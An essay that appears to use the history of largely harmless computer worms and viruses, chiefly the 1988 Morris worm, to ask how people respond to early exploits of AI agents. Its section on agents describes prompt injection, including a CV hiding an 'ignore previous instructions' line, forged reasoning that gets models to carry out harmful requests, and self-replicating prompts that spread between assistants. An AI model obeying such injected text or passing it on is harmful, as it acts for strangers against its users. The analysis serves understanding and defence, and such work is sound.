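# What harmless computer worms and viruses teach about early exploits of AI agents

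## Self-spreading programs, AI agents and the question

Computer worms and viruses are programs that copy themselves and spread to other machines. Several of the earliest were pranks, experiments or demonstrations. The Morris worm of 1988 disrupted thousands of computers but contained no code for destroying anything, and the Samy worm of 2005 left a line of praise for its author on people's MySpace profiles. Researchers have since shown that a piece of text can spread like a worm between AI agents, which are language models that can send email, edit files and browse the web. In 2026 agents caused their first incidents on the open internet, some of which did little harm.

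An attack that works but hurts almost nobody shows defenders that a weakness is real without showing them serious harm. The history of worms and viruses offers several decades of evidence on how people respond to such attacks.

### Worms, viruses and payloads

People have mixed up the words "worm" and "virus" from the start. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, a paper on the 1988 worm, the computer scientist Eugene Spafford (1991) distinguished them by how they spread. A worm runs on its own and sends a full working version of itself to other machines. A virus adds itself to another program, called the host, and does nothing until someone runs that program. Under a broader definition that is now common, the host can also be a document or a disk.

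"Worm" is short for "tapeworm", John Brunner's name for such programs in a 1975 science fiction novel. Researchers at Xerox borrowed the word for experimental programs that moved between machines to do useful work. Because of that history, some people argued in 1988 that a destructive program should be called a virus rather than a worm. Spafford disagreed, arguing that the name should depend on how a program spreads because its intent and effect are hard to judge. Under his definitions, neither word implies that a program is harmful or harmless.

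Much of the harm a self-spreading program does depends on its payload, which is whatever it does besides spreading, if anything. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) describes two viruses that spread in almost the same way, through the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. The Stoned virus displayed the message "Your PC is now Stoned!" on one in eight starts from an infected diskette. On 6 March, the Michelangelo virus overwrote parts of the hard disk with random data.

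An exploit is a way of using a flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. Many viruses of the floppy-disk era hardly needed one because people carried infected disks from one computer to another, but the 1988 worm relied on several. A proof of concept is a working demonstration that an attack is possible, made without the aim of profiting from it.

An attack is "in the wild" once it reaches systems whose owners did not agree to take part. Most attacks never do. White and colleagues at IBM knew of thousands of viruses for DOS, then the usual PC operating system, but fewer than 10% of them had turned up in a real incident among the several hundred thousand PCs the group monitored. The rest were rarely seen outside antivirus researchers' collections.

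### The reproduction number

Whether an outbreak grows depends on the reproduction number, or R, a quantity borrowed from epidemiology. R is the average number of new copies that each copy produces before someone removes it.

If eight infected machines each infect two others on average (R = 2), the next three steps bring 16, 32 and 64 new infections. If R is one half, they bring four, two and one, and the outbreak totals about 16 machines, including the original eight, even if nobody does anything more to stop it. In general, a starting group of N leads to N × Rⁿ new infections at step n, which grows without limit when R is above one and shrinks towards zero when R is below one.

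White and colleagues built their models from two rates. The "birth rate" is how often an infected machine infects another, and the "death rate" is how often someone finds and removes an infection. R is the birth rate divided by the death rate. If an infected PC passes a virus on once every five days and its owner takes ten days to notice, R is 2. If owners start noticing after four days, R drops to 0.8 and the virus dies out, even though nobody has fixed the weakness that let it in. Defenders can therefore stop a virus by keeping R below one, without blocking every infection.

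The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread through groups of agents, gives the rule in another form: if each contact infects with probability p, the spread should grow once agents interact with more than 1/p others. If p is one in five, that means more than five contacts.

Real outbreaks are less regular than the doubling example. A virus with R above one can still die out by chance while it is rare. Growth can also be much slower than doubling, because people mostly swap disks and files within small circles. White and colleagues found that it could be roughly linear. R also falls as fewer uninfected machines remain. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of 30 AI assistants whose users exchanged documents, and seeded each group with three poisoned files. Assistants that were infected early passed the infection to between 1.3 and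 2.1 others on average, and the figure dropped below one as uninfected assistants became scarce. Transmission was very uneven, with 53% of the infected assistants infecting nobody and the most prolific fifth causing 69% of the transmissions.

R measures only spread. A program with a high R may reach nearly everyone without deleting anything if it has no payload, while one with an R of 0.3 can still wipe the disks of the few people it reaches.

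### AI agents and prompt injection

On its own, a language model can only take in text and produce more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it a goal and connecting it to tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among these tools, and calls the connecting code "scaffolding".

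Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the day's email. The model writes a request to open the mailbox. The scaffolding carries it out and pastes the messages into the text the model is working from. The model writes its next request, perhaps to open an attachment, and the cycle repeats until the job is done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, identifies this ability to take actions as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI.

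Pasting is the weak point because it puts the user's request and a stranger's email in the same run of text, and the stranger may have written something that looks like a request. Prompt injection is the placing of text in what an AI system reads so that the system takes it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate has no access to the recruiter's system but can still try to influence the model by hiding a line in a CV that tells it to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

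Security specialists had seen a similar problem with SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website puts whatever a visitor types in a form directly into an SQL command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterized queries, which set the command's structure before adding the visitor's text, so the database can't treat that text as a command.

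The repair depends on SQL having a strict grammar. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no grammar that separates commands from information, and that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C similarly writes that there is only ever a "next token" inside the model.

Developers wrap each stretch of text in tags that mark its source, such as the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and train the model to give each source a different degree of authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags work. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity to estimate which source the model attributes each piece of text to. Then they put a whole conversation inside user tags. The classifiers still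 identified passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning as reasoning, with an average probability of 85%, against 2% for user text.

Attackers can exploit this confusion. Ye and colleagues forged reasoning that argued for carrying out harmful requests, and the attack succeeded 61% of the time. When they reworded the forgeries to keep the argument but not the style, the success rate fell to 10%. In a separate test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. A model can be influenced more by how a text sounds than by the tags that mark where it came from.

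It is less clear how much of this problem better engineering can remove. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that preventing every attack is impossible in models that handle instructions and data through the same internal representations with no enforced separation. The proof does not rule out making attacks rare. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported OpenAI's admission that such attacks may never be fully "solved".

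Newer models are harder to fool. OpenAI built an attacking model, GPT-Red, and used its injections to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022 and has tracked it on his blog since. He recorded a July 2026 evaluation in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's coding agent running Anthropic's recent models. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing the problem was solved.

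*Share-Borne AI Virus* gives some reason for that caution. It took 4,002 development runs to find an attack that would spread between assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, so training had made such an attack harder to find but had not ruled it out. The attack is a self-replicating prompt, an injection that makes the agent reading it pass the same text on to other agents.

### Three predictions

Suppose, then, that somebody uses an exploit in the wild and little damage follows. There are three rival predictions about what comes next.

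The optimistic view is that people prepare. On this view, the event is a near miss, meaning it could have caused serious harm but did not, and people learn from it what they would otherwise have learned from a disaster. Reynolds (1989), in *Helminthiasis of the Internet*, a retrospective on the 1988 worm, quoted a professional group as saying that the worm had "sent a clear warning". Some journalists went further and credited the worm's author with doing the computer community a favour.

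This prediction is true only if the event has a warning effect, meaning a lasting improvement in defence that would not have come, or would have come later, without the event. Repairs that were already on their way don't count, and neither does a brief period of alarm or vigilance. Spafford expected more security consciousness "for at least a short while", but thought it possible that nothing significant would change anywhere.

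The second prediction is that people get used to the risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people come to accept unsafe practices because nothing bad has followed. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after managers had accepted a known fault on earlier flights. In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI. In a passage Willison quotes, Rehberger says organizations confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

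These two predictions are opposites, though both are based on the same event. The expected loss from an attack is the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the damage it does. A harmless exploit is evidence that the chance is higher than people thought. It can also be evidence that the damage is lower, for instance when a safeguard contained the attack, but not when the damage was small only because the attacker chose to leave out the payload. Spafford observed that the 1988 worm could easily have included destructive commands, so its mildness was very weak evidence of how much damage the next worm would do.

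The third prediction is that people with worse aims will imitate the early exploits. They may copy the method, by adding a payload to an exploit that someone published as a joke, or copy the behaviour, after seeing the first author get attention and a light punishment. Spafford worried about copied behaviour, and warned that excusing computer vandalism whenever its authors plead good intentions "may encourage new incidents". Copied methods are a problem for the optimists, because the technical description that lets defenders repair a flaw also helps attackers find it. The professional group that Reynolds quoted still favoured publication, and called attempts to conceal how the worm worked short-sighted.

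All three predictions can be true of the same event. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular in early 2026. Within a few days, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reported all three predictions from security experts. One called the network a "wake-up call". Willison named it his current pick for the most likely cause of a "Challenger disaster". Others thought attackers could use it to test prompt injections before trying them on bigger targets. An engineer may fix the flaw in the same week that a million users decide the risk is tolerable and a thief saves a copy of the exploit. The predictions conflict over whether improvements in defences outweigh the harm from complacency and imitation.

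## What makes a self-spreading program harmless

People call a self-spreading program harmless for four reasons: the author meant no harm, the payload does no harm, no serious harm resulted, or the owners of the machines agreed to let the program in. A program can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Intent is hard to check because outsiders mostly have only the author's word for it. The payload is easier to check, since anyone with the code can read it. The outcome depends partly on luck, and the author may never have asked the owners for consent.

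### Experiments with permission

*50 years of malware?* (Kopriva, 2021) went back to the better sources and concluded that Creeper, a 1971 program that many histories describe as the first computer virus, "wasn't malware in any sense of the word". Bob Thomas, a programmer at the research company BBN, was developing a way for programs to move between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, to use a machine with spare capacity or the data they needed. Creeper demonstrated the idea by moving from one machine to the next and printing "I'm the Creeper: catch me if you can". It removed itself from each machine as it left, so there was never more than one copy. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that copied itself, making it a worm, and a program called Reaper that found and stopped the copies.

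Creeper was harmless in all four senses. Tomlinson told the blogger js, in *Q&A with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper “Virus”*, that it could have visited at most 28 machines and that it caused no problems on any of them. The machines' operators were collaborators who had let BBN install the underlying system, and BBN ran Creeper only a few times.

Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory also had the cooperation of the people whose machines they used, but one of their worms got out of control. Shoch and Hupp first reported the work in *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (1980) and described it again in *The "Worm" Programs* (1982). Their worms ran on whichever of the laboratory's 100 or so Alto computers were idle, often at night. A running copy queried one machine after another until it found an idle one, then sent it a request to restart and load the worm over the network. One worm displayed a cartoon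 of the day on screens around the building, and another divided up the work of drawing an animation. People sometimes left disks in their machines, so Shoch and Hupp reassured them by leaving out the code needed to write to a disk.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running and came back to find dozens of crashed machines. If anyone restarted one, the worm soon loaded itself and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted while moving between machines, so every new copy failed while the surviving ones kept trying to replace the failed ones. Some of the computers were in locked rooms where nobody could reach them. The worm had an emergency stop, a special network message, which shut down every copy but left "100 dead machines scattered around the building".

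A worm can do damage even if the computers' owners cooperate, its authors mean well and it carries no destructive payload. In this case, the damage was limited because the worm couldn't write to disks and its authors could stop it. They then added more error checks and a "worm watcher" program that could shrink or shut down any worm that grew too large. After that the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

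### Pranks without permission

In January 1975 John Walker, a programmer at a large American engineering company, was tired of mailing tapes to users who wanted copies of ANIMAL, a guessing game he had written for UNIVAC mainframes. As Walker recalls in *The Animal Episode*, his solution was a routine called PERVADE. While someone played the game, PERVADE searched every directory the player had access to and put a copy of the game in any that lacked one. Other people shared some of those directories, and when they played the game, it spread to theirs. Eventually a user with administrator privileges played it, and a copy entered the system library, where everybody could run it. Sites also exchanged tapes, and about a week after its release in San Francisco the game was well established on a company machine near Washington, D.C.

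PERVADE checked carefully that it would not overwrite anyone's files, and this check eventually stopped it from spreading. After UNIVAC changed the format of its file tables in 1976, PERVADE could no longer find any directory it classed as safe to copy into, so ANIMAL became an ordinary game again. By Walker's account, the managers of the affected systems were amused. He had wanted them to think about what a malicious program could have done by the same route, but almost none of them did. ANIMAL was harmless in intent, payload and outcome, but it spread without the owners' permission.

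Elk Cloner, the first virus to spread between personal computers in the wild, was more of a prank. Rich Skrenta wrote it as a ninth-grader near Pittsburgh. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The father of the virus* (2007), many of his friends had stopped accepting floppy disks from him because he kept adding taunting messages to them. Early in 1982 he released a virus that added the messages automatically. When someone started an Apple II computer from an infected disk, the virus stayed in memory and copied itself to other disks as people used them. On the fiftieth start, pressing the reset keys brought up a poem by Skrenta. The Christian Science Monitor's *A quarter century of tech bugs* reports that the virus reached his maths teacher and later strangers.

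*The Program with a Personality* (Levy and Crandall, 2020) analyzes the Elk Cloner virus. The virus's pranks, which included flashing text and a reset key that froze the machine, changed only the computer's temporary memory, so restarting cleared them. The lasting damage came from the copying. To make room for itself, the virus overwrote part of the disk, which on some disks held code needed for starting up. It also overwrote two further sections reserved for the operating system, although it would have fitted in the empty space next to them. This may be why some infected disks crashed. Levy and Crandall call Elk Cloner "largely benign", which seems fair, but someone who had checked only the pranks would have missed the damage caused by copying.

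A search of 9,368 Apple II disk images from the internet found no infections, though about a quarter of the disks could have carried the virus. The virus probably never spread far.

The Concept virus of 1995 was a proof of concept that spread in the wild through Microsoft Word documents. Its author wrote it in Word's macro language, which lets a document carry small programs. When a user opened an infected document, the virus copied itself into Word's main template, and from there into other documents the user saved. The section labelled as the payload contained only a remark that this was enough to prove the author's point.

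Victims lose something even when a program's payload is empty. In 1994 the antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev argued in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* that people lost far more through the time and money they spent removing viruses than through data that viruses deliberately destroyed. He gave no figures, but described a partially sighted lawyer who relied on software that enlarged the text on the screen. When the software's maker learned that the lawyer's computer had a fairly mild virus, it refused all technical support until the virus was gone and the lawyer had reinstalled the software.

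### Damage from spreading alone

In December 1987 a student at Clausthal-Zellerfeld in West Germany wrote a program that he later said was meant to send Christmas greetings to his friends at the university. According to Virus Bulletin (1990), people found a file in their mailboxes with a message inviting them to run it and enjoy themselves. When run, the program drew a Christmas tree on the screen, looked up the user's contacts in two address files, mailed a copy of itself to all of them and then deleted itself. It was a worm because it needed no host program, but a person had to run each copy.

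The first known infection was on 9 December. The program spread from the European academic network to an American one and then, on 15 December, to VNet, IBM's private worldwide network, which came to a standstill two days later. The program contained nothing to scramble or delete other people's files. Ducklin (2022) points out in *The CHRISTMA EXEC network worm* that it did its damage by using up network capacity.

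A greeting that mails itself can clog a network if enough people run it. Suppose each copy goes to ten people and three of them run it, so that the reproduction number, R, is 3. Starting from one copy, the tenth step produces 3¹⁰ = 59,049 new copies, which send about 590,000 messages. If only one person in ten ran it, the tenth step would produce one new copy and ten messages. The author controls what the program does when it runs, but not how many people run it. Real address lists overlap, so there would be fewer new victims than calculated here, but messages to people who already had the program would still clog the network.

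On 21 December 1987, Ross Patterson wrote that this program could not spread in the same way on the Internet, which was then a separate network. In his message, which Frantz (1999) quoted on a mailing list, he explained that the program needed many machines running the same IBM system, a way to send people runnable files that they hadn't requested, and a good supply of addresses. He was right about this program, but the Morris worm spread across the Internet by other means less than a year later.

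Slammer, released in January 2003, spread without anyone opening anything. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software and did nothing except send copies of itself to random addresses. The traffic overloaded networks around the world, put cash machines out of service and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle.

Sasser (2004) also lacked a destructive payload, but it made computers crash and restart continually, according to a list of major viruses in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The exploit itself caused this, because it could crash the part of Windows that Sasser used to get in. A program with no payload can therefore still do damage through its traffic, its exploit or, as with Elk Cloner, its copying code.

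### Cohen, Bontchev and useful viruses

Some researchers have gone further and argued that a virus could do good. The best known is Fred Cohen, who wrote some of the first academic work on computer viruses. His case, as Bontchev presents it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Nothing in the definition of a virus requires it to do harm.
2. Self-copying is a technique, and people can use it well or badly.
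3. Some useful jobs suit it. Cohen proposed a virus that compresses files to save disk space, and a program that copies itself around a network and deletes temporary files.
4. An author can keep such a program under control. The network program would enter only machines where the owner had placed a file inviting it in, and copies that did too little work would shut down.

Cohen offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus. He had not yet paid anyone when *Are There Good Viruses?*, an undated web guide, described the offer.

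Bontchev agreed that self-copying is not harmful in itself, but he doubted that it was useful for the jobs Cohen proposed or that Cohen's controls were strong enough. He asked members of an online virus forum why they disliked the idea of a beneficial virus and sorted their answers into twelve objections. Some of these objections no longer hold if every computer owner consents in advance.

| Objection | Reasoning | If the owners consent |
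|---|---|---|
| Control | The author can't predict or limit where the virus goes | Answered, if the program enters only machines whose owners invited it |
| Recognition | Antivirus software will raise false alarms | Partly answered: owners can adjust the software, but this may let real viruses in |
| Wasted resources | Copies use up disk space, memory and processor time | Survives, though owners may accept the cost |
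| Bugs | The author can't recall or repair copies already in circulation | Survives, unless the author can update or stop every copy |
| Compatibility | Some programs stop working after a virus alters them | Partly answered: owners can test for problems first |
| Effectiveness | A program that doesn't copy itself could do the same job | Survives |
| Unauthorized changes | Nobody should alter other people's data without permission | Answered |
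| Copyright and support | Altering a program may void the owner's right to support | Survives, unless the virus leaves other programs alone |
| Misuse | An attacker can add a destructive payload | Survives |
| Responsibility | Irresponsible virus writers will use "good" viruses as an excuse | Survives |
| Trust | People feel that they have lost control of their machines | Mostly answered |
| Bad name | People reject anything called a virus | Survives, unless the author calls it something else |

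Consent has to come in advance because asking at the last moment can interrupt the computer's work. Cruncher, a real virus that compressed files, asked for permission before installing itself in memory. Bontchev objected that such a question could be fatal if it interrupted a computer running hospital equipment.

The hardest objection to answer is that ordinary programs can do the same jobs, such as compressing files or deleting temporary ones, without the risks of self-copying. Mark Ludwig, who wrote books about virus writing, published a virus that encrypted disks to protect their owners' privacy. It had a setting that turned off automatic spreading, and Bontchev concluded that the virus was practical only when people used that setting.

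The Xerox worm also supports the objection about bugs, because it crashed machines whose users had cooperated. Bontchev overstated this when he wrote that the crashes forced the researchers to stop. Shoch and Hupp report that they later ran the worm successfully for weeks, but only after building much better controls. Cohen's network program had weaker controls. It checked only for a file with the right name, and an attacker could easily have edited the program to remove the check and add something malicious.

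Bontchev thought a self-copying program could meet all twelve objections. His example was antivirus software that distributes its own updates across a company's network. When an employee's PC logs in, the software checks which version the PC has and offers the latest one. Employees can refuse, but then they can't use the network, which belongs to the company. The software replaces only older copies of itself and leaves other programs alone.

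Most people would call this a software update, as Bontchev admitted, so the disagreement was partly about the word "virus". Cohen's formal definition covers even a disk-copying utility that happens to be on the disk it copies. Cohen was right that useful self-copying programs are possible, but the successful ones hardly resemble what most people mean by a virus. Bontchev has the stronger argument about programs that arrive uninvited.

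Welchia, a worm released in August 2003, caused harm despite its helpful payload. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as another worm, Blaster, then removed Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix for the flaw. It did this without permission, and its search for more machines flooded networks with traffic. It also took a decision away from administrators, who may have good reasons to test a fix before installing it.

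Welchia at least had an expiry date. *Strategies of Computer Worms* (2005) records that it shut itself down in early 2004, though a second version appeared that February, set to run for another three months. But expiry dates are unreliable. The same work notes that many worms never stop because their stopping code is faulty, and that other people often alter worms to remove the limit.

### Harmless as a description of the outcome

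From here on, "harmless" describes an exploit's outcome, because the three predictions about preparation, complacency and imitation all begin with an attack that did little damage. An exploit counts as harmless if it destroyed or stole nothing important and put nobody in danger, even if it wasted people's time and interrupted their work. ANIMAL, Elk Cloner and Concept were harmless by this standard. The Christmas program barely met it, and Slammer did not.

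The definition leaves out consent because no exploit in the wild has it. Intent and payload still help us explain why an outcome was mild and judge whether the next one is likely to be. But a program may not do what its author intended. Robert Morris told the jury at his trial that he had designed his 1988 worm to make only one copy of itself on each machine, but it often made more.

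## The Morris worm of 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that had spread to computers across the United States by the next morning. Many of these computers became unusable because so many copies of the worm were running on them.

In 1988 the Internet linked more than 60,000 computers, mostly for research. The General Accounting Office's report to Congress, *Computer Security Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), describes more than 500 separate networks with nobody responsible for the whole. Each site handled its own security, and researchers often managed the computers part-time.

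### The four routes

The worm could run only on VAX computers and Sun-3 workstations that used a Berkeley-derived version of the Unix operating system. It had four ways to spread from one such machine to another.

One was a flaw in finger, a service that gave out information about a computer's users, such as their full names and telephone extensions. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* explains that the program answering these requests set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request but never checked that the request would fit. The worm sent 536 bytes. The extra 24 overwrote the record of where the computer should go when the program finished, and redirected it to instructions hidden in the request. The attack worked only on VAX machines, although the Sun version of finger had the same flaw. In *The Internet Worm Program*, Spafford (1988) reports that he asked three graduate students to write an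 attack for the Sun, and they did it in under three hours.

The worm also spread through sendmail, the program that delivered electronic mail. Sendmail had a debugging mode in which a tester could address a message to a set of commands instead of a person, and the receiving machine would run them. Sendmail was hard to configure, so many manufacturers and administrators left the debugging mode available. According to Seeley, programmers had opened this loophole by accident while fixing earlier security bugs.

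The worm also exploited trust between machines. Unix let people list other computers from which users could log in without a password. The worm read these lists to find likely targets. The listed computers often had the infected machine on their own lists, so the worm could often log in to them without a password.

The last route was guessing passwords. Unix kept encrypted passwords in a file that every user could read, so the worm could encrypt a guess the same way and check whether it matched. It tried the account name, the same name backwards and the user's own names, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the dictionary stored on the machine. Some sites told Spafford that this method quickly broke more than half their passwords. Since people often used one password on several computers, a correct guess could open other machines too.

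Programmers could repair finger and sendmail within days. Trusted logins and easy passwords were harder to fix because people liked them. Seeley pointed out that users who had to remember many passwords might write them down.

Some people had already found the flaws. In May 1988 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, apparently broke in through a similar bug in a different finger program. An administrator there noticed that Berkeley's version had the same problem and wrote to Berkeley about it, but Seeley says nobody at Berkeley realized how serious it was. Spafford also passed on a second-hand report that Morris had told staff at Carnegie Mellon University about the finger bug more than a year before the worm.

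### One copy in seven

Infected machines kept attacking each other, so a machine that already had a copy of the worm would often receive another. Morris had evidently anticipated this, because each new copy was designed to check whether another was running on the same machine. If so, the two exchanged random numbers to decide which would quit. But one copy in seven, chosen at random, skipped the check and kept running.

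Suppose the worm arrives at one machine seventy times. On average, ten of those copies (one in seven) skip the check and never quit. The other sixty eliminate one another until one is left. Even if the check works perfectly, the machine ends up with about eleven copies, instead of the one it would have without the exception.

The number of permanent copies therefore keeps growing as more copies arrive. According to Spafford's chronology of the outbreak, a machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 attacks through finger between midnight and 7:30 a.m., all from computers at Cornell. If every attack had succeeded, about 32 of the copies would have been permanent.

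Spafford thought that Morris probably added the exception, which made the worm so disruptive, to keep defenders from using the worm's own check against it. Without the exception, a defender could have run a fake copy that made every real one quit. Seeley suggested that it may have been a precaution against a copy that had stopped responding.

Spafford came to think the exception was probably the main cause of the overloading, while Seeley treated it as one of several. A copy that was selected to quit kept guessing passwords for some time first. A new copy tried to infect at least one other machine before it checked for other copies on its own machine. It also started without its parent's record of which machines were already infected, so it often attacked the machine it had just come from. Any error in the exchange of numbers made a copy permanent. Errors were more likely on a heavily loaded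 machine, so overloading produced more permanent copies, which added to the load.

Seeley recorded what this did to the main computer in his department at the University of Utah. The worm got in at 11:49 p.m. Eastern time, when the computer's "load average", roughly the number of jobs waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2. The load reached 5 after half an hour and 16 after 72 minutes. Five minutes later, the computer hit its limit of 100 active jobs and nobody could use it. Jeff Forys, who was looking after the machine, killed all the copies, but new ones arrived and pushed the load to 27 within about 20 minutes. He then shut the computer down. When it was running again, the load climbed to 37 even though he was killing copies continuously.

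### The first three days

Accounts differ on when the outbreak began. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), the account by the team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), cites mail logs from Cornell which suggest that Morris had been testing the sendmail attack since 19 October and tested or launched the finished worm at 5:02 p.m. on 2 November. A commission appointed by Cornell to investigate put the release shortly after 7:26 p.m., according to *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989). The FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018) says the worm was released at about 8:30 p.m. from a computer at MIT. The first reports from other sites date from around 9 p.m.

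Many of the first people to see the worm did not recognize it. Pascal Chesnais of MIT's Media Lab took it for a local program that had run out of control. His group killed the strange processes, went out for dinner and ice cream, and only then worked out that something was arriving by mail. Spafford blamed a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. His machine was too overloaded for him to read the message that would have explained the problem. Before dawn, the astronomer and security investigator Clifford Stoll sent out a description, *Virus on the Arpanet* (1988). He cautioned readers, "I'm tired, so don't believe everything that follows," and warned of hundreds or thousands of jobs bringing machines to a halt.

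Staff at Berkeley made faster progress and had identified two of the routes by 11:40 p.m. Just before 6 a.m. on Thursday, one of them, Keith Bostic, sent out a repair for sendmail. He also suggested renaming the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The worm needed the compiler on each new machine to build itself, so renaming it blocked even the routes the staff did not yet understand.

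But the defenders were sharing their discoveries over the network that the worm was disrupting. Spafford's chronology and the MIT account record some long delays:

| Information | When someone had it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing sendmail is not enough | Before 3 a.m. Thursday, at sites including Berkeley and MIT | Spafford announced it at 2:50 p.m., after repaired machines at Purdue caught the worm again |
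| How the finger attack works | About 8 a.m. Thursday, at Berkeley | The discoverer's message to colleagues went unread for at least 12 hours |
| Spafford's first warning, with Bostic's repair | 8:18 a.m. Thursday | It reached the University of Maryland at 9 p.m. |
| How the finger attack works, found again | 6 p.m. Thursday, at Purdue | A mail error kept the explanation from leaving Purdue |

The most unfortunate delay affected a warning from Morris's side. Morris telephoned Andy Sudduth, an acquaintance at Harvard, who posted the warning anonymously to a mailing list for network specialists at 3:34 a.m. on Thursday. It passed on an apology, "I'm sorry", and gave three instructions: turn off or repair finger, rebuild sendmail without its debugging option, and turn off a service that let users run commands on other machines. The message was delayed because a computer that relayed mail for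 the list was out of action. According to Seeley, its operators had shut it down to fight the worm.

Eichin and Rochlis say that the warning was stuck there for 20 hours, but the time stamps they reproduce show a delay of almost 47 hours, which agrees with Seeley's "almost two days". The warning reached MIT at 5:59 a.m. on Saturday, when most sites had already removed the worm. Prompt delivery might have helped a great deal, because the message told people to deal with finger and was sent nearly 16 hours before a detailed description of that attack circulated widely on Thursday evening. Still, some administrators might have hesitated to act on an anonymous note whose writer hoped it was "a hoax".

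*A nice summary of the Cornell report* (1989) is a version of the university's article that the user "comer" posted to a newsgroup. It lists the commission's findings, including that Morris made only "minimal efforts" to halt the worm and told nobody in a position of responsibility about it. The warning he sent through Sudduth contained useful information, but he could also have telephoned the people running the network.

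Many sites responded by cutting themselves off. The Media Lab stopped exchanging mail with the outside, and Chesnais told users in a notice that this would last until someone found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email". Late on Thursday morning the Defense Communications Agency closed the links between the research network Arpanet and the military's unclassified network, Milnet, for about 24 hours.

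Disconnecting a computer protected it from reinfection, which mattered at places like MIT's Statistics Center, where staff could not clear the computers because they kept reinfecting each other. But GAO concluded that disconnection worked only in the short run and impeded communication about fixes. MIT and Berkeley, which did much of the work of analyzing the worm, never cut their outside links. One group at MIT first switched off network equipment for everyone. After complaints from people whose computers did not run Unix, it found a better compromise by turning the equipment back on and unplugging only the Unix machines.

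By Thursday night Berkeley had published repairs for both finger and sendmail, and staff at Purdue had found a way to keep the worm out without altering any system software. The worm used a temporary file called "sh", so it could not build itself if an administrator had created a directory with that name in the right place. Most sites were clear by Friday evening, but the disruption lasted much longer at some than at others. Perry Metzger recalled on the Bugtraq mailing list in 1998 that Bellcore, a telephone research company, shut down most of its network in the morning and had most of it back the same evening. Spafford knew of sites that had still not reconnected more than three weeks later.

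University experts did most of this work, with little help from the government. There was no plan for such an emergency, and people who found the worm did not know whom to tell. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had no Unix expert on site, received conflicting instructions and had trouble judging which to trust. In response to these problems, the Defense Department soon founded CERT, an emergency response team.

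The defenders also had to decide whether to publish their reconstructions of the worm's source code. Eichin and Rochlis's group explained the worm's methods but kept the code private, because someone could have added a destructive line or two and released it again. Spafford thought secrecy could only work temporarily. By 8 December he knew of eleven reconstructions, and hundreds of sites had captured the program itself.

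### How many machines

Most retellings say that the worm infected 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the Internet. *The Morris worm infected 10% of the Internet in 1988* (Toohey, 2025) is a recent example. The figure comes from a television interview on the Thursday evening.

A Boston crew visited MIT and interviewed two of its computing managers, who said the Internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis, who worked with the managers, call the 10% "a pure guess", though one that seemed reasonable at the time. Some reporters explained that applying MIT's rate to the whole Internet would give up to 6,000 infected machines. Others reported that the worm had hit at least 6,000.

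The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's, tells much the same story in *The Submarine* (2005), an essay about how publicity firms influence the news. He says he was there when the number was "cooked up" and compares its later spread to that of "a little worm". Graham is not a neutral witness, and he thanks Morris for reading a draft, but the MIT account and GAO both support him on the main point. He is a little unfair in treating the 60,000 as just someone's guess, since Spafford traces it to a presentation at a meeting of Internet engineers the month before.

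Multiplying the two numbers would make sense only if MIT were typical, but infection rates varied widely between sites. Ohio State University had no infections because the worm could not run on the kinds of machine it found there. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempts in 12 hours and no infections. At the research institute SRI, between a third and a half of the roughly 120 machines in one centre were infected.

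A Harvard researcher who asked users across the Internet told GAO that the total was more likely between 1,000 and 3,000, or about 2% to 5% of the network. That may be too low. A report from Stanford on the Friday said the worm had reached most of the Unix machines on campus, and gave a figure of about 2,500 machines. If that was the number of Unix machines at Stanford, more than 1,250 were infected there alone. The Cornell commission said only that the total was "surely in the thousands".

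A better count is probably impossible. The worm kept its working parts in memory and deleted its files from the disk. Administrators got rid of it by restarting their computers, which, as Graham points out, also removed the evidence that it had been there.

### What it cost

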